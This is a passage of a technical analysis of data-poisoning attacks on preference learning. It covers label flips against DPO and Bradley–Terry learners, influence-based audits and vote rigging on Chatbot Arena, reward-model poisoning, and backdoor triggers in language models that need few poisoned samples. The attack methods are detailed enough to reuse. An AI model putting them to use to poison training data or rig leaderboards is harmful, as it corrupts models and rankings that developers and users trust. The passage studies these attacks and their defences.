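In the example with ten axes, suppose λ = 1 and the slope of σ is at least 0.1 for every comparison, at all weights between the learned and target weights. Then m is at least 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11, and a leftover gradient of length 1.1 puts the learned weights within 0.1 of the target. With λ = 10, m is at least 20 and the distance is at most 0.055.

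A larger λ thus makes the attack more tolerant of error, but it also changes g. Suppose the attacker aims at distance D from the reference weights and accepts an error of e. Raising λ by 1 then adds up to D to the length of g, but only e to the leftover gradient the attacker can tolerate. So the penalty still raises the number of flips needed when the target lies in the same direction as the honest optimum but further out.

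To get from weights to policies, Yang and colleagues use a condition from a lemma by Nika and colleagues, which limits the leftover gradient to m/(2√d) times the permitted policy error. The factor √d is unnecessary, and the proof of the lemma doesn't use it. When the weights move by a small vector δ, the answer probabilities for a prompt change in total by the average distance of ψ·δ from its mean. With features of length at most 1, ψ·δ lies between −‖δ‖ and ‖δ‖, so this average, and therefore the total change in probabilities, is at most ‖δ‖. A leftover gradient of m times the permitted error is therefore small enough. With 768 features, this allows the attacker a leftover gradient 55 times as long as the published condition does.

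A certificate rules out a small leftover gradient, but the developer wants to rule out weights near the target. This requires the reverse argument, that nearby weights imply a small leftover gradient. The curvature of the loss is at most λ + ‖V‖₂²/4, which is 26 in the example at λ = 1, so weights within 0.5 of the target leave a gradient of at most 13. To exclude them, the developer has to set ε to 13, which lowers the length limit for ‖g‖ = 30 from 30 flips to 17. This still doesn't exclude distant weights, which can give almost the same policy.

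The same inequality gives a guarantee that does not depend on a target. At the honest optimum, the gradient of the poisoned loss is Vx, so K flips can move the learned weights by at most the sum of the lengths of the K longest columns, divided by m. If m is 11, nine flips of unit columns move the weights by at most 0.82. Yang and colleagues prove bounds of this type for modified DPO learners in their later work on defences. The bounds cover every set of at most K flips and hold after every step of gradient descent, so they also apply to training that stops early. Yang and colleagues assume that the weights stay within a fixed distance of the reference, because the slope of σ falls to about 0.00005 at a gap of 10 and the data then contribute almost no curvature.

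### Whole flips and fractional ones

If labels can be flipped fractionally, finding the smallest exact attack becomes the linear programme that Kusaka and colleagues solve. Its minimum is a lower bound on the number of whole flips needed. This bound is at least as strong as the one from sorted projections, because the flips must match g in every direction, not just along u.

If the programme has no solution, no number of flips can reach the target exactly. In the kettle example, the two equations would require flipping the first comparison −0.88 times and the second 2.19 times. Both values are outside the range 0 to 1, so even an attacker who could set fractional labels would fail.

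When a solution exists, the gap between whole and fractional flips depends on d. A corner solution has at most d fractional entries, so rounding them adds fewer than d flips to the programme's minimum. Rounding also leaves some of the gradient uncancelled. If the attacker rounds each fractional entry up with a probability equal to its value, and down otherwise, the errors average to zero and the expected squared length of the leftover gradient is at most dB²/4. At least one way of rounding does no worse than this average, so some set of whole flips leaves a gradient no longer than B√d/2.

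This bound doesn't grow with N, but the curvature does. With ten features and unit columns, the leftover is at most 1.58. At 1,000 comparisons and m = 11, the learned weights are within 0.14 of the target. At 100,000 equally well-spread comparisons, m is about 1,001 and the weights are within 0.0016 of the target.

NP-hardness is therefore a weak defence when comparisons greatly outnumber features. Finding the smallest exact attack may be infeasible, but an attacker can solve the linear programme, round the result and get very close to an exact attack with fewer than d extra flips, where d is the number of features. This approach works less well against language models because d is large. With 4,096 features, rounding could add thousands of flips and leave a gradient up to 32 times as long as the longest column.

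### What the search methods need from the geometry

Yang and colleagues propose two search methods. The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A) treats sums of columns as points in a lattice and searches for a point near −g, with a penalty of τ² per flip. Minimising this penalised objective gives the smallest exact attack if every set with k fewer flips than that attack leaves a squared residual above kτ². The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A) is greedy and repeatedly flips the comparison whose column has the greatest absolute cosine with the gradient still to be cancelled. It provably finds a K-flip attack if γ is below b/((2K − 1)B), where b is the length of the shortest column. For ten flips and columns of equal length, this requires every pair of columns to have an absolute cosine below about 0.053.

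Few large datasets can meet the condition for BMP-A. With 768 features and 160,000 comparisons, γ is at least 0.036 by the Welch bound, so the guarantee cannot cover more than 14 flips. BAL-A's condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of comparisons grows and the number of dimensions stays fixed, because more of the smaller sets come close to −g by chance.

When coherence is high, meaning that many columns point in similar directions, a few flips can have a large combined effect, which weakens the coherence certificate. High coherence also makes it difficult for a greedy method to identify one particular set of flips, but this doesn't protect the learner, because an attacker can often flip a similar comparison instead.

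### Tests on known flips

In their experiments, Yang and colleagues flipped a random set of labels, added up the corresponding columns and gave the search method the total as −g. They then checked how many of the original flips the method recovered.

The synthetic-data test of BAL-A used 20 random columns in 64 dimensions, five flips and 200 trials. BAL-A recovered the flips almost perfectly while τ was below about 0.68, the largest value that met the margin condition, and missed more of them above it. A separate guarantee, that the lattice search uses no column more than once, requires τ to be at least 1.69. No value of τ met both conditions, so the near-perfect recovery occurred without the second guarantee.

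BMP-A searched 200 columns in 200 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.197. Recovery was guaranteed for up to three flips and was perfect in that range. It declined only gradually as the number of flips rose to 60.

The tests on real data used Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a public dataset of paired responses. A frozen language model, DistilBERT, converted the responses into 768 features, and Yang and colleagues trained a log-linear DPO policy on 20,000 pairs with β = 1. They didn't scale the features to length 1, and the longest column in the subset for BAL-A measured 3.47, above the theoretical maximum of 2β = 2. For such data, the length limit is valid only if the measured length replaces 2β.

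BAL-A again recovered the flips almost perfectly at low τ, this time seven flips among 50 comparisons. For BMP-A, Yang and colleagues planted ten flips among 401 comparisons and allowed 15 attempts. They compared a random subset (coherence 0.807) with one chosen for low coherence (0.263). The method recovered more flips in the low-coherence subset and often cancelled nearly the whole gradient after about ten flips. In the random subset, wrong choices sometimes made the remaining gradient longer. This can happen because the selection rule uses an absolute value, so the method may pick a column that points the wrong way and flip it anyway.

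On one set of 50 SHP comparisons, both methods found exactly the seven planted flips, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in 0.00014 seconds. Retraining on the flipped labels produced a policy at a distance of 0.224 from the one trained on honest labels, so about 11% of the probability moved from some answers to others. In the SHP runs, the distance from the target policy was about 0.012.

The distance of 0.012 is weak evidence that the methods found the right flips, because it changed little when a high τ made BAL-A miss most of them. Yang and colleagues attribute the small change to the small number of comparisons. But an attack that misses most of the flips should leave the policy close to the honest one, which was 0.224 from the attacked policy in the matched case. The two distances may therefore come from training runs that are not directly comparable.

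None of these tests had more comparisons than features. If the columns are also linearly independent, as random ones almost always are, Vx = −g has only one solution, and the pseudo-inverse finds it without a search. The problem is harder when comparisons outnumber features. Yang and colleagues later ran BMP-A in that setting, on 160,000 SHP comparisons with 384 features, and flipped 48,000 labels as a stress test for defences. For a problem of that size, the recovery guarantee could apply to at most ten flips.

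The tests also don't measure how many flips a freely chosen target would require, because planting the flips first ensures that a small exact attack exists. For an arbitrary policy, −g is rarely a sum of whole columns. With 50 independent columns, Vx = −g has at most one solution, which would almost always contain fractions or values outside the range from 0 to 1, so the attacker would usually have to approximate the target.

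## Changing first place on a leaderboard of language models

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard also known as LMArena, visitors compare two answers from anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by score. In this plain ranking, each vote's column in Φ marks only the winner and the loser, so the features are known and fixed, as the theory requires. The attacker only has to raise one language model's score above another's.

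With two models, the number of poisoned comparisons needed to change first place can be found by subtraction. Suppose A has beaten B 2,510 times and lost 2,490 times, a lead of 20 wins. Flipping one of A's wins to a loss cuts the lead by 2, so 10 flips produce a tie and 11 put B first. Deleting one of A's wins or adding a loss cuts the lead by only 1, so either method takes 21 changes. A ridge penalty changes none of these numbers, because it shrinks the gap between the two scores without changing its sign.

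If model A beats model B in a share p of N comparisons, reversing their order takes about N(p − 1/2) flipped votes. That number grows with N, but the fraction of the dataset that must be flipped (0.2% here) depends only on how close the two models are.

### The comparison graph

With more models, the comparisons form a graph that has the models as nodes and an edge between any two that have met. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of comparisons between models i and j, pᵢⱼ the predicted chance that i wins, and eᵢ the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Without a penalty, the curvature of the loss is

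H = Σ cᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ, with cᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼpᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs. This is the weighted Laplacian of the graph. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of one model's edges, and each entry off the diagonal is minus the weight of one edge. For any vector x of score changes,

xᵀHx = Σ cᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)².

The sum is zero if every score rises by the same amount, so software fixes one score before inverting H. The sum is also small if x is constant within each of two groups of models and there are few comparisons between the groups, because only those comparisons contribute. A small eigenvalue of H therefore indicates groups of models that have rarely been compared with each other.

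Suppose twenty models form two groups of ten. Within each group, every pair has met 400 times and split the wins evenly. Another 40 comparisons, spread evenly over the models, are between the groups, and the first group won 22 of them. The direction that moves the groups apart then has an eigenvalue of about 2, compared with about 1,000 for directions within a group. (The corresponding singular values of Φ are about 2.8 and 63.) The 36,000 comparisons within the groups give no information about which group is stronger. Flipping three of the first group's 22 wins changes the score from 22–18 to 19–21 and drops all ten leading models below the other ten. A ridge penalty would not prevent this, because it shrinks the gap between the groups and the effect of each flip by about the same factor.

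### The influence of one comparison

On a real leaderboard, an attacker cannot try every set of comparisons. A dataset of 57,477 votes contains 1.65 billion pairs of votes, and refitting the model for each would take far too long. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, replace most of the refits with one formula. If comparison n counts 1 + ε times in the loss instead of once, the scores change by about

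−εH⁻¹gₙ,

where gₙ is the gradient of that comparison's loss, or its pull with the sign reversed. Adding a copy corresponds to ε = 1 and deleting the comparison to ε = −1. A flip changes the scores by about −H⁻¹z. The attacker computes the effect of every comparison on the gap between two chosen models, sorts the results and takes the largest.

The formula treats H as constant and assumes that effects add up, so the attacker has to check the answer by refitting the model. In the example with two models, H is about 1,250 and the gap is 0.0080. Each flip closes the gap by 0.0008, so the formula correctly predicts a tie at 10 flips. But it also predicts that 20 added losses are enough to change the order, and they only produce a tie.

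In an electrical analogy, each edge is a conductor whose conductance is its weight, and a unit current flows from model i to model j. Flipping a comparison between any two models changes the gap between i and j by the voltage between those two models. The voltage is highest between i and j themselves, so flipping a direct comparison between them has the greatest effect. If all pairs are joined equally strongly, flipping a comparison that involves only one of i and j has half that effect, and flipping one that involves neither has none.

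Deletions are different because the pull of a comparison depends on how surprising its result was. When two leaders have almost equal scores, a comparison between them has a pull of about half its length. A leader's loss to a much weaker model has a pull of nearly its full length, so deleting that loss can help the leader more than deleting a loss to the other leader.

### Two audits of published votes

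Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, used the influence formula to look for small sets of comparisons whose removal changes which models are in the top k. They start with the closest pair of models with one in the top k and one outside it, delete the most influential comparisons and refit. For about 50,000 comparisons, checking the top 1 and the top 5 took under three minutes on a personal computer.

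On Chatbot Arena, deleting two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the top model. Both were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to far weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, and without them it overtook GPT-4-1106-preview. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two originally led, but only this order fits the deleted votes. One user had asked how to package Python classes, and the other had asked for C++ projects for a CV. GPT-5.1, which the team used as a judge, preferred the GPT-4 answer both times, so the votes may have been unusual.

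*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the method to flips and additions. It also corrects each estimate for the change in curvature, dividing it by 1 − h for a deletion and 1 + h for an addition, where h is the comparison's weight times zᵀH⁻¹z. If a comparison is the only link between two groups of models, h is 1 and the estimate for deleting it is infinite, which is correct because nothing would then determine the groups' relative positions.

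The table gives the number of changes that each group of researchers found sufficient to replace the top model or team. The figures for additions come from the version in which the attacker chooses the winner.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Deletions (Huang, Shen and colleagues) | Deletions (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flips | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
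| Chatbot Arena, judged by a language model | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |

Several of these numbers are higher than necessary. On WebDev Arena, one team deleted ten times as many votes as the other to change first place. On Chatbot Arena, three flips is also more than the minimum if both teams fitted the same model to the same votes. Flipping a vote removes its effect, as deleting it would, and adds the opposite effect, so flipping the two votes that Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted would also change first place.

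It is also doubtful that the failed searches show that added votes can't change first place. When two models are nearly tied, adding a win for the rival over the leader has about half the effect of the best possible flip. Repeating that vote should therefore change first place with roughly twice as many additions as flips. For MT-bench that is about 92, fewer than the 167 the search allowed. Oyarhoseini and colleagues seem to have let the search add each possible result only once, which would rule out repeating a vote. This limit would matter most on leaderboards with few models.

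### Expert annotators or wide margins

In MT-bench, 58 experts, mostly graduate students, judged answers to 80 multi-turn questions. Changing the leader from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 takes 2.74% of the comparisons, almost 800 times the share needed on Chatbot Arena. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is likely because the annotators were experts and the questions were carefully written.

The paper's appendix suggests that the number of deletions needed to change the leader depends heavily on score margins. Removing every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model raised that number from 2 to 38. Removing the models in second to fifth place raised it to 63. The remaining votes came from the same public and covered the same kind of prompts, so the increase must come from the wider gap between the leader and its closest remaining rival.

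Even 63 deletions are 0.1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about a twenty-fifth of the share for MT-bench. Much of that difference arises because Chatbot Arena has more models. MT-bench has six, so the average model takes part in a third of all comparisons, or about 1,120. Chatbot Arena has 64, so the average model takes part in about 1,800 of the 57,477. Relative to these averages, the deletions amount to 8% for MT-bench and 3.5% for Chatbot Arena, which is about a twofold difference. This calculation is rough because leading models appear more often than average.

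Other datasets also provide evidence against expertise as the main explanation. When a language model replaced the experts as the judge for MT-bench, changing the leader still took 1.67% of the comparisons. Changing the leader of the tennis ranking took 2.16%, although match results don't depend on annotators. Basketball results are just as objective, but 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the top team.

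Annotator quality can still matter because random votes narrow the margins between models. If 30% of voters choose at random, a model that would otherwise win 60% of its comparisons wins only 57%, and the share of comparisons that must be flipped to erase its lead falls from 10% to 7%. Separating the two explanations would require experts and ordinary users to judge the same pairs of answers.

### When confidence intervals must separate

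A lead of 20 wins in 5,000 comparisons is well within chance, so a careful reader would call the two models tied. For B's lead over A to be statistically significant at the 95% level, B would need to be ahead by about 1.96 × √5,000, or 139 wins. That takes 80 flips, compared with 11 to put B narrowly ahead.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a similar test. They counted an attack as successful only if the lower model's confidence interval ended up entirely above that of the model it overtook. Meeting this test took about 13 times as many actions on average as changing the order alone. The average covers whichever boundary in each ranking was closest to changing, which was usually not first place. On Chatbot Arena, it was the boundary between 22nd and 23rd, where the deletions needed rose from 2 to 19 and the flips needed rose from 1 to 12. On WebDev Arena, the deletions needed rose from 3 to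 342.

Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that accounts for uncertainty by letting models share a place if their intervals overlap. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that 29 deletions changed the set of models in first place in this ranking, compared with 2 in the plain ranking.

### Rigging the vote from outside

Members of the public can add votes but cannot flip or delete other people's. The site chooses which two models they see and hides the names until they have voted, so anyone trying to rig the ranking has to identify the models from their answers and work with whatever pairs come up.

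Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker trying to raise a target model's rank in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). A simple classifier that counts the words in an answer could tell a target model from others with over 95% accuracy on well-chosen prompts. The attacker voted for the target when the classifier detected it and otherwise abstained. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts because the target appeared rarely. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 prompts.

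These figures assume 95% detection accuracy and no protection against bots. The real site already had bot protection and rate limits, and its developers were adding login and CAPTCHA checks. They told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

An attacker who votes only on pairs that include the target model wastes most of the prompts. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) had their attacker vote on every pair. This works because the comparison graph connects the models' scores, so a rival's loss lowers its score relative to the target's even when the target isn't in the pair. They tested the attack on 1.7 million recorded votes for 129 models.

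The attack scenarios differ in whether the attacker has the full voting record or only the published scores, knows the models' names, knows how the site chooses pairs, and has to contend with other people voting at the same time. In the scenario most favourable to the attacker, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target models by about 10 places on average, from around 92nd. The gain was only about 4 places if the attacker voted only when the target appeared. If the site never showed the target, voting on other pairs still raised it by 5 or 6 places.

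Min and colleagues use 20,000 votes in their main experiment, or about 2,000 for each place gained, although they write in their abstract that hundreds are enough to improve a ranking. They also ran a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 existing votes, in which the attacker had to identify the models with a classifier. The targets rose by an average of 5 places when the attacker had the voting record and 3 when the attacker had only the published scores.

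*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, describes an attack that needs almost no computation. The attacker votes for the target model whenever it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models shown. On a public set of over 100,000 votes for 55 models, many targets gained 2 or 3 places with fewer than 2,000 rigged votes. With 10,000, some gained as many as 15 places, or 20 if the attacker recalculated the ranking before every vote. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they already had more votes.

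Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared their influence method with an attack from Min and colleagues in a test where random pairs appeared one at a time. The influence method took about 74 actions on average to move a model across an adjacent boundary in the ranking, and the older attack took about 92. The influence method had an advantage because it used the full voting record to calculate H, whereas the version of the older attack they chose relies on published scores. Min and colleagues also have a version that uses the record, and it did better than the scores-only version in their realistic simulation.

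An attacker can also change the graph by entering more models. Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of the existing model whose copies most helped the target. Most targets gained between 1 and 7 places, and one went from 19th to 4th. If win rates followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the copies would have no systematic effect, because their results would agree with the existing scores. The attack relies on models that do unusually well or badly against particular opponents.

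Removing a model can have a similar effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from Chatbot Arena, along with its 6.2% of the comparisons, 28 other models moved by up to 10 positions. An outsider cannot remove a model, but a leaderboard's operator does so whenever it retires one and discards its votes.

### Upper limits on the attack cost

If the order changes after a refit, the K changes found by the audit are enough to change it. An attacker able to make those changes to that dataset therefore needs at most K, though a smaller set may also work. The influence formula can miss a smaller set when its comparisons have a large effect together but little effect individually. Huang, Shen and colleagues call this masking and acknowledge that their method cannot certify a leaderboard as robust.

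A ranking with a small K can still usually survive random deletions. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and on the other eight datasets they tested, it stayed the same in every trial. Deleting two votes was enough to change first place because the method had searched the whole dataset for votes with that effect.

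HodgeRank is a ranking method that chooses scores by least squares so that each winner's score exceeds the loser's by as close to 1 as possible. Its Laplacian, L = ΦΦᵀ, depends on which items were compared but not on which won, so a flip changes the scores by exactly −2L⁺z, whatever else the attacker flips. The attacker can sort these effects to find the exact smallest set of flips that reverses two chosen items. Spectral ranking orders items by how often a random walk visits them, where the walk tends to move from losers to winners. If few comparisons join two groups, those comparisons alone determine how the walk divides its time between the groups, so this method has the same weakness as Bradley–Terry. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (2022), by Ke Ma, Qianqian Xu and colleagues, treats attacks on both methods as a game between the attacker and the ranking algorithm, and proves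 that an attacker with complete information can make the algorithm produce a chosen ranking.

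## Measured attacks on neural reward models and language models

The counts so far assume fixed features, but training a neural reward model or a language model usually changes its features. Flips that are equivalent in linear theory can then have different effects, as Kusaka and colleagues' tests showed. Researchers therefore have to train such a model on poisoned data to measure how many poisoned comparisons it takes to shift it.

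### Promoting or demoting one option

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels to make a reward model score a chosen option above or below as many others as possible. They made the task hard by promoting the option with the lowest score and demoting the one with the highest. Their data came from language model answers, automated control (simulated robots and Atari games) and Amazon product reviews. The table gives the results of their best promotion attacks.

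| Reward model | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of language-model answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, neural | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews, neural | 5% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, linear | 10% | 100% |
| Hopper robot | 5% | over 60% |
| Hopper robot | 10% | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker2D robots | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

The figures for control and reviews are averages over five runs. The result for the language model, LLaMA-7B from 2023, comes from a single run because the model was so expensive to train.

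The safety dataset has 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is about 90 flips. Wu, Wang and colleagues say the number is low because the data repeat a limited set of prompts and answers, so many comparisons involve options identical or similar to the target. In a plain ranking, if an item has lost all 90 of its comparisons, flipping them makes it the winner of all 90 and puts it at or near the top. This takes 90 flips whether the dataset has 30,000 comparisons or three million.

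On the Amazon reviews, the linear model needed twice as many flips as the neural one. This may be because a neural network can fit flipped labels near the target while still fitting unflipped labels elsewhere, whereas a linear model uses the same few weights for every option. The neural model fitted all of its training labels, and the linear model fitted 92.3% of them, which is consistent with this explanation. The evidence comes from one dataset, and the best attack differed between the two models, but it shows that a lower bound proved for a linear model can't be assumed to hold for a neural model trained on the same comparisons.

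An attacker may also need less mathematics than the linear analyses use. On the robots, the best promotion attack used the same inverse-curvature calculation as the influence formula for leaderboards, but on images and text, choosing comparisons by their similarity to the target often worked as well or better. Success declined slowly when the attacker could see only part of the data.

The effect carried over to a language model trained with the poisoned reward. Before the attack, the model gave a randomly chosen target answer less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1% of the labels raised this to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%.

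### Defences that look for suspicious comparisons

These attacks barely changed the reward models' accuracy on test data, so a developer who checks only accuracy would probably miss them. Wu, Wang and colleagues tried removing comparisons with unusual features, removing those with the highest loss, and training with ALIBI, a method that adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it. None of these defenses had a significant effect on the safety data, even though the attacker flipped only 0.3% of the labels.

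ALIBI worked best on the Amazon reviews. With 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60% and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. It also helped on two of the three robots, but attacks that flipped 10% of the labels were still fairly successful there. The other two defences had little effect in most tests.

Removing high-loss examples can fail because a model that has learned from poisoned data predicts those data well. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. On three tasks, nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than the clean examples, so removing high-loss examples would have discarded mostly clean data. The researchers suggest that removing low-loss examples instead might help.

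Spreading the labelling among more people is another option. The full version of the safety dataset has about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled by 70 annotators, so four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. An average annotator labels about 1.4%, almost five times the share that was enough in the experiment, but a malicious one would also have to be assigned the relevant comparisons. Wu, Wang and colleagues recommend having many people judge each pair and taking the majority vote.

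### Preference training of language models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 language models with DPO on poisoned preference data and compared them. In one test, they poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF, roughly 4,800 comparisons, to make the models mention a particular name when the prompt contained a trigger. They then measured how much more often each model mentioned the name than a model trained on clean data did.

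The average increase over four target names ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models weren't consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama-2 family, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. The increase also varied by target name within a model, and for Llama-2-7b it was 4 points for one company's name and 95 for another's.

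The dataset and the share of poisoned data were the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models, including the features they had already learned. A percentage measured on one language model is therefore a poor guide to another. In linear theory, the number of poisoned comparisons needed also depends on the features, but the attacker can calculate their effect in advance.

Fu and colleagues also report a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the strength of the effect. This doesn't show whether the share or the absolute number of poisoned examples matters, because the two rise together in a dataset of fixed size.

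The newest test, from October 2026, shows that a model can learn poisoned preferences without acting on them often. Wu, Hong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset to make models express a negative view of AI when prompted about it. They ran the test once on each of two models.

| Measurement | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs ranked as the attacker wanted, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
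| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New AI prompts answered as the attacker wanted, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

They suggest that the gap arises because DPO trains the model only to prefer one answer over another. Suppose the attacker's answer starts with a probability of 0.1% and the rejected answer with 1%. If training changes these to 0.5% and 0.05%, the model ranks the pair as the attacker wants, but it still gives the attacker's answer only once in 200 attempts on average.

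The test can't show how much of the gap this explains. It measured rankings on the training pairs but used new prompts to generate text, so part of the drop may come from preferences that didn't generalise. Measuring rankings on new pairs would separate the two causes.

### Does the number grow with the dataset?

In linear theory, the number of comparisons an attacker must add to reach a fixed target grows in proportion to the honest data, as long as new honest comparisons resemble the old ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, seems to contradict this. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce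 gibberish after a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoors also took effect after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

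Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of poisoned examples by clean text. To separate the effects of model size and data quantity, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, with similar results. They then fine-tuned a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples plus poisoned ones meant to make it comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and tests on GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same result.

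These experiments cover pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to predict text, and none of them used preference comparisons. They also don't show that a pretraining backdoor would reach users. In a further test on smaller models, the backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning.

### A trigger as a direction that honest data don't cover

The two results can both be right, because honest text almost never contains a rare trigger. In a linear model, the trigger corresponds to a direction that honest data hardly cover. Shifting the model in that direction takes few poisoned comparisons, and the number needed grows slowly.

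A linear model with two features shows this. The first feature is 1 if an answer has the behaviour the attacker wants, and the second is 1 only if the prompt also contains the trigger. A feature of the prompt alone would cancel in the feature difference. Suppose honest comparisons hold the first weight at −2, so the behaviour normally wins 12% of the time. The attacker wants it to win 73% of the time on prompts with the trigger. This requires the two weights to sum to 1, so the second must be 3.

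Let the trigger occur in a share r of the N honest comparisons, and let the behaviour lose in all of those. The attacker adds K comparisons in which the trigger is present and the behaviour wins. The second weight settles at 3 when

Kσ(−1) = 3λ + rNσ(1), which gives K = 3λ(1 + e) + e·rN.

At λ = 1, the attacker needs the following numbers of comparisons.

| Honest comparisons | Trigger never occurs | Trigger in 1 of 10,000 | Trigger in 1 of 100 |
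|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 | 14 | 283 |
| 100,000 | 12 | 39 | 2,730 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 283 | 27,194 |

The calculation treats the first weight as fixed. This is nearly true, because the comparisons with the trigger have a net pull of only 3 on it, and thousands of other honest comparisons hold it in place.

The number of poisoned comparisons needed is constant if honest data never contain the trigger. Otherwise, it grows in proportion to the dataset size N, at a rate that depends on how common the trigger is. Honest data do cover ordinary prompts, so the near-constant result gives no reason to expect that a small number of poisoned comparisons will still change the model's behaviour on those prompts as the dataset grows.

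The fine-tuning experiment fits this explanation, but it is a weaker test than its hundredfold range of data sizes suggests. For each poisoned example, Souly and colleagues always included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. The data that grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples were harmless instructions, which had little bearing on whether the model should comply with a harmful request.

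### Where the linear explanation may fail

The explanation depends on how the penalty scales. With an averaged loss and a fixed λ, K grows with N even for a trigger that never appears in honest data. Language-model training usually averages the loss, but it normally stops well before the weights reach a minimum. In a single pass of gradient descent, each example with the trigger changes the trigger's weight by the learning rate times the example's gradient for that weight, and examples without the trigger contribute nothing to that gradient. If the penalty is weak enough, the number of poisoned examples therefore determines the weight, regardless of how much clean data comes between them.

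Some measurements don't fit a model with fixed features. Souly and colleagues implanted another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and found that it slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. In the linear model, the penalty could weaken a backdoor, but clean examples without the trigger could not. Souly and colleagues also found that the attack took more poisoned examples when many of them appeared in the same training batch. They suggest that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. A theory based only on the minimum of the loss has no such requirement.

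Copying poisoned examples also worked less well in a language model than it does in the linear model, where K copies of one well-chosen comparison do at least as well as K different ones. In a supervised fine-tuning test on classifying the sentiment of tweets, Wu, Hong and colleagues found that 100 independently generated poisoned examples gave a success rate of at least 99%, while 200 examples that repeated or paraphrased about 50 originals gave a rate below 8%. They think the 50 or so originals may have covered too narrow a range of texts for the model to generalise. Each result comes from one run, and the two setups also differed in their clean data.

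A neural network also may not represent a trigger as a separate direction. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally when given a similar but different trigger, which suggests that they represented the trigger separately. But Fu and colleagues found that poisoning can also work with triggers that were not in the poisoned data. Honest examples that resemble a trigger might therefore weaken the attack even if none contains it.

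A direct test would train the same reward model on honest datasets of 10,000 to a million comparisons and vary how often the trigger occurs in them, with honest annotators rejecting the behaviour each time. For each dataset, the experimenters would find the fewest poisoned comparisons that achieve a fixed success rate on new prompts. They would have to hold constant the penalty's strength relative to the summed loss and repeat each run with several random seeds.

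If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned comparisons needed should depend on how many honest comparisons contain the trigger, and hardly at all on the total number of comparisons. As the dataset grows, the number needed should stay flat if no honest comparisons contain the trigger, and rise about tenfold with each tenfold increase in data if 1% of them do. A steep rise in the first case or no rise in the second would count against the explanation.

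## Learners that limit the influence of each comparison

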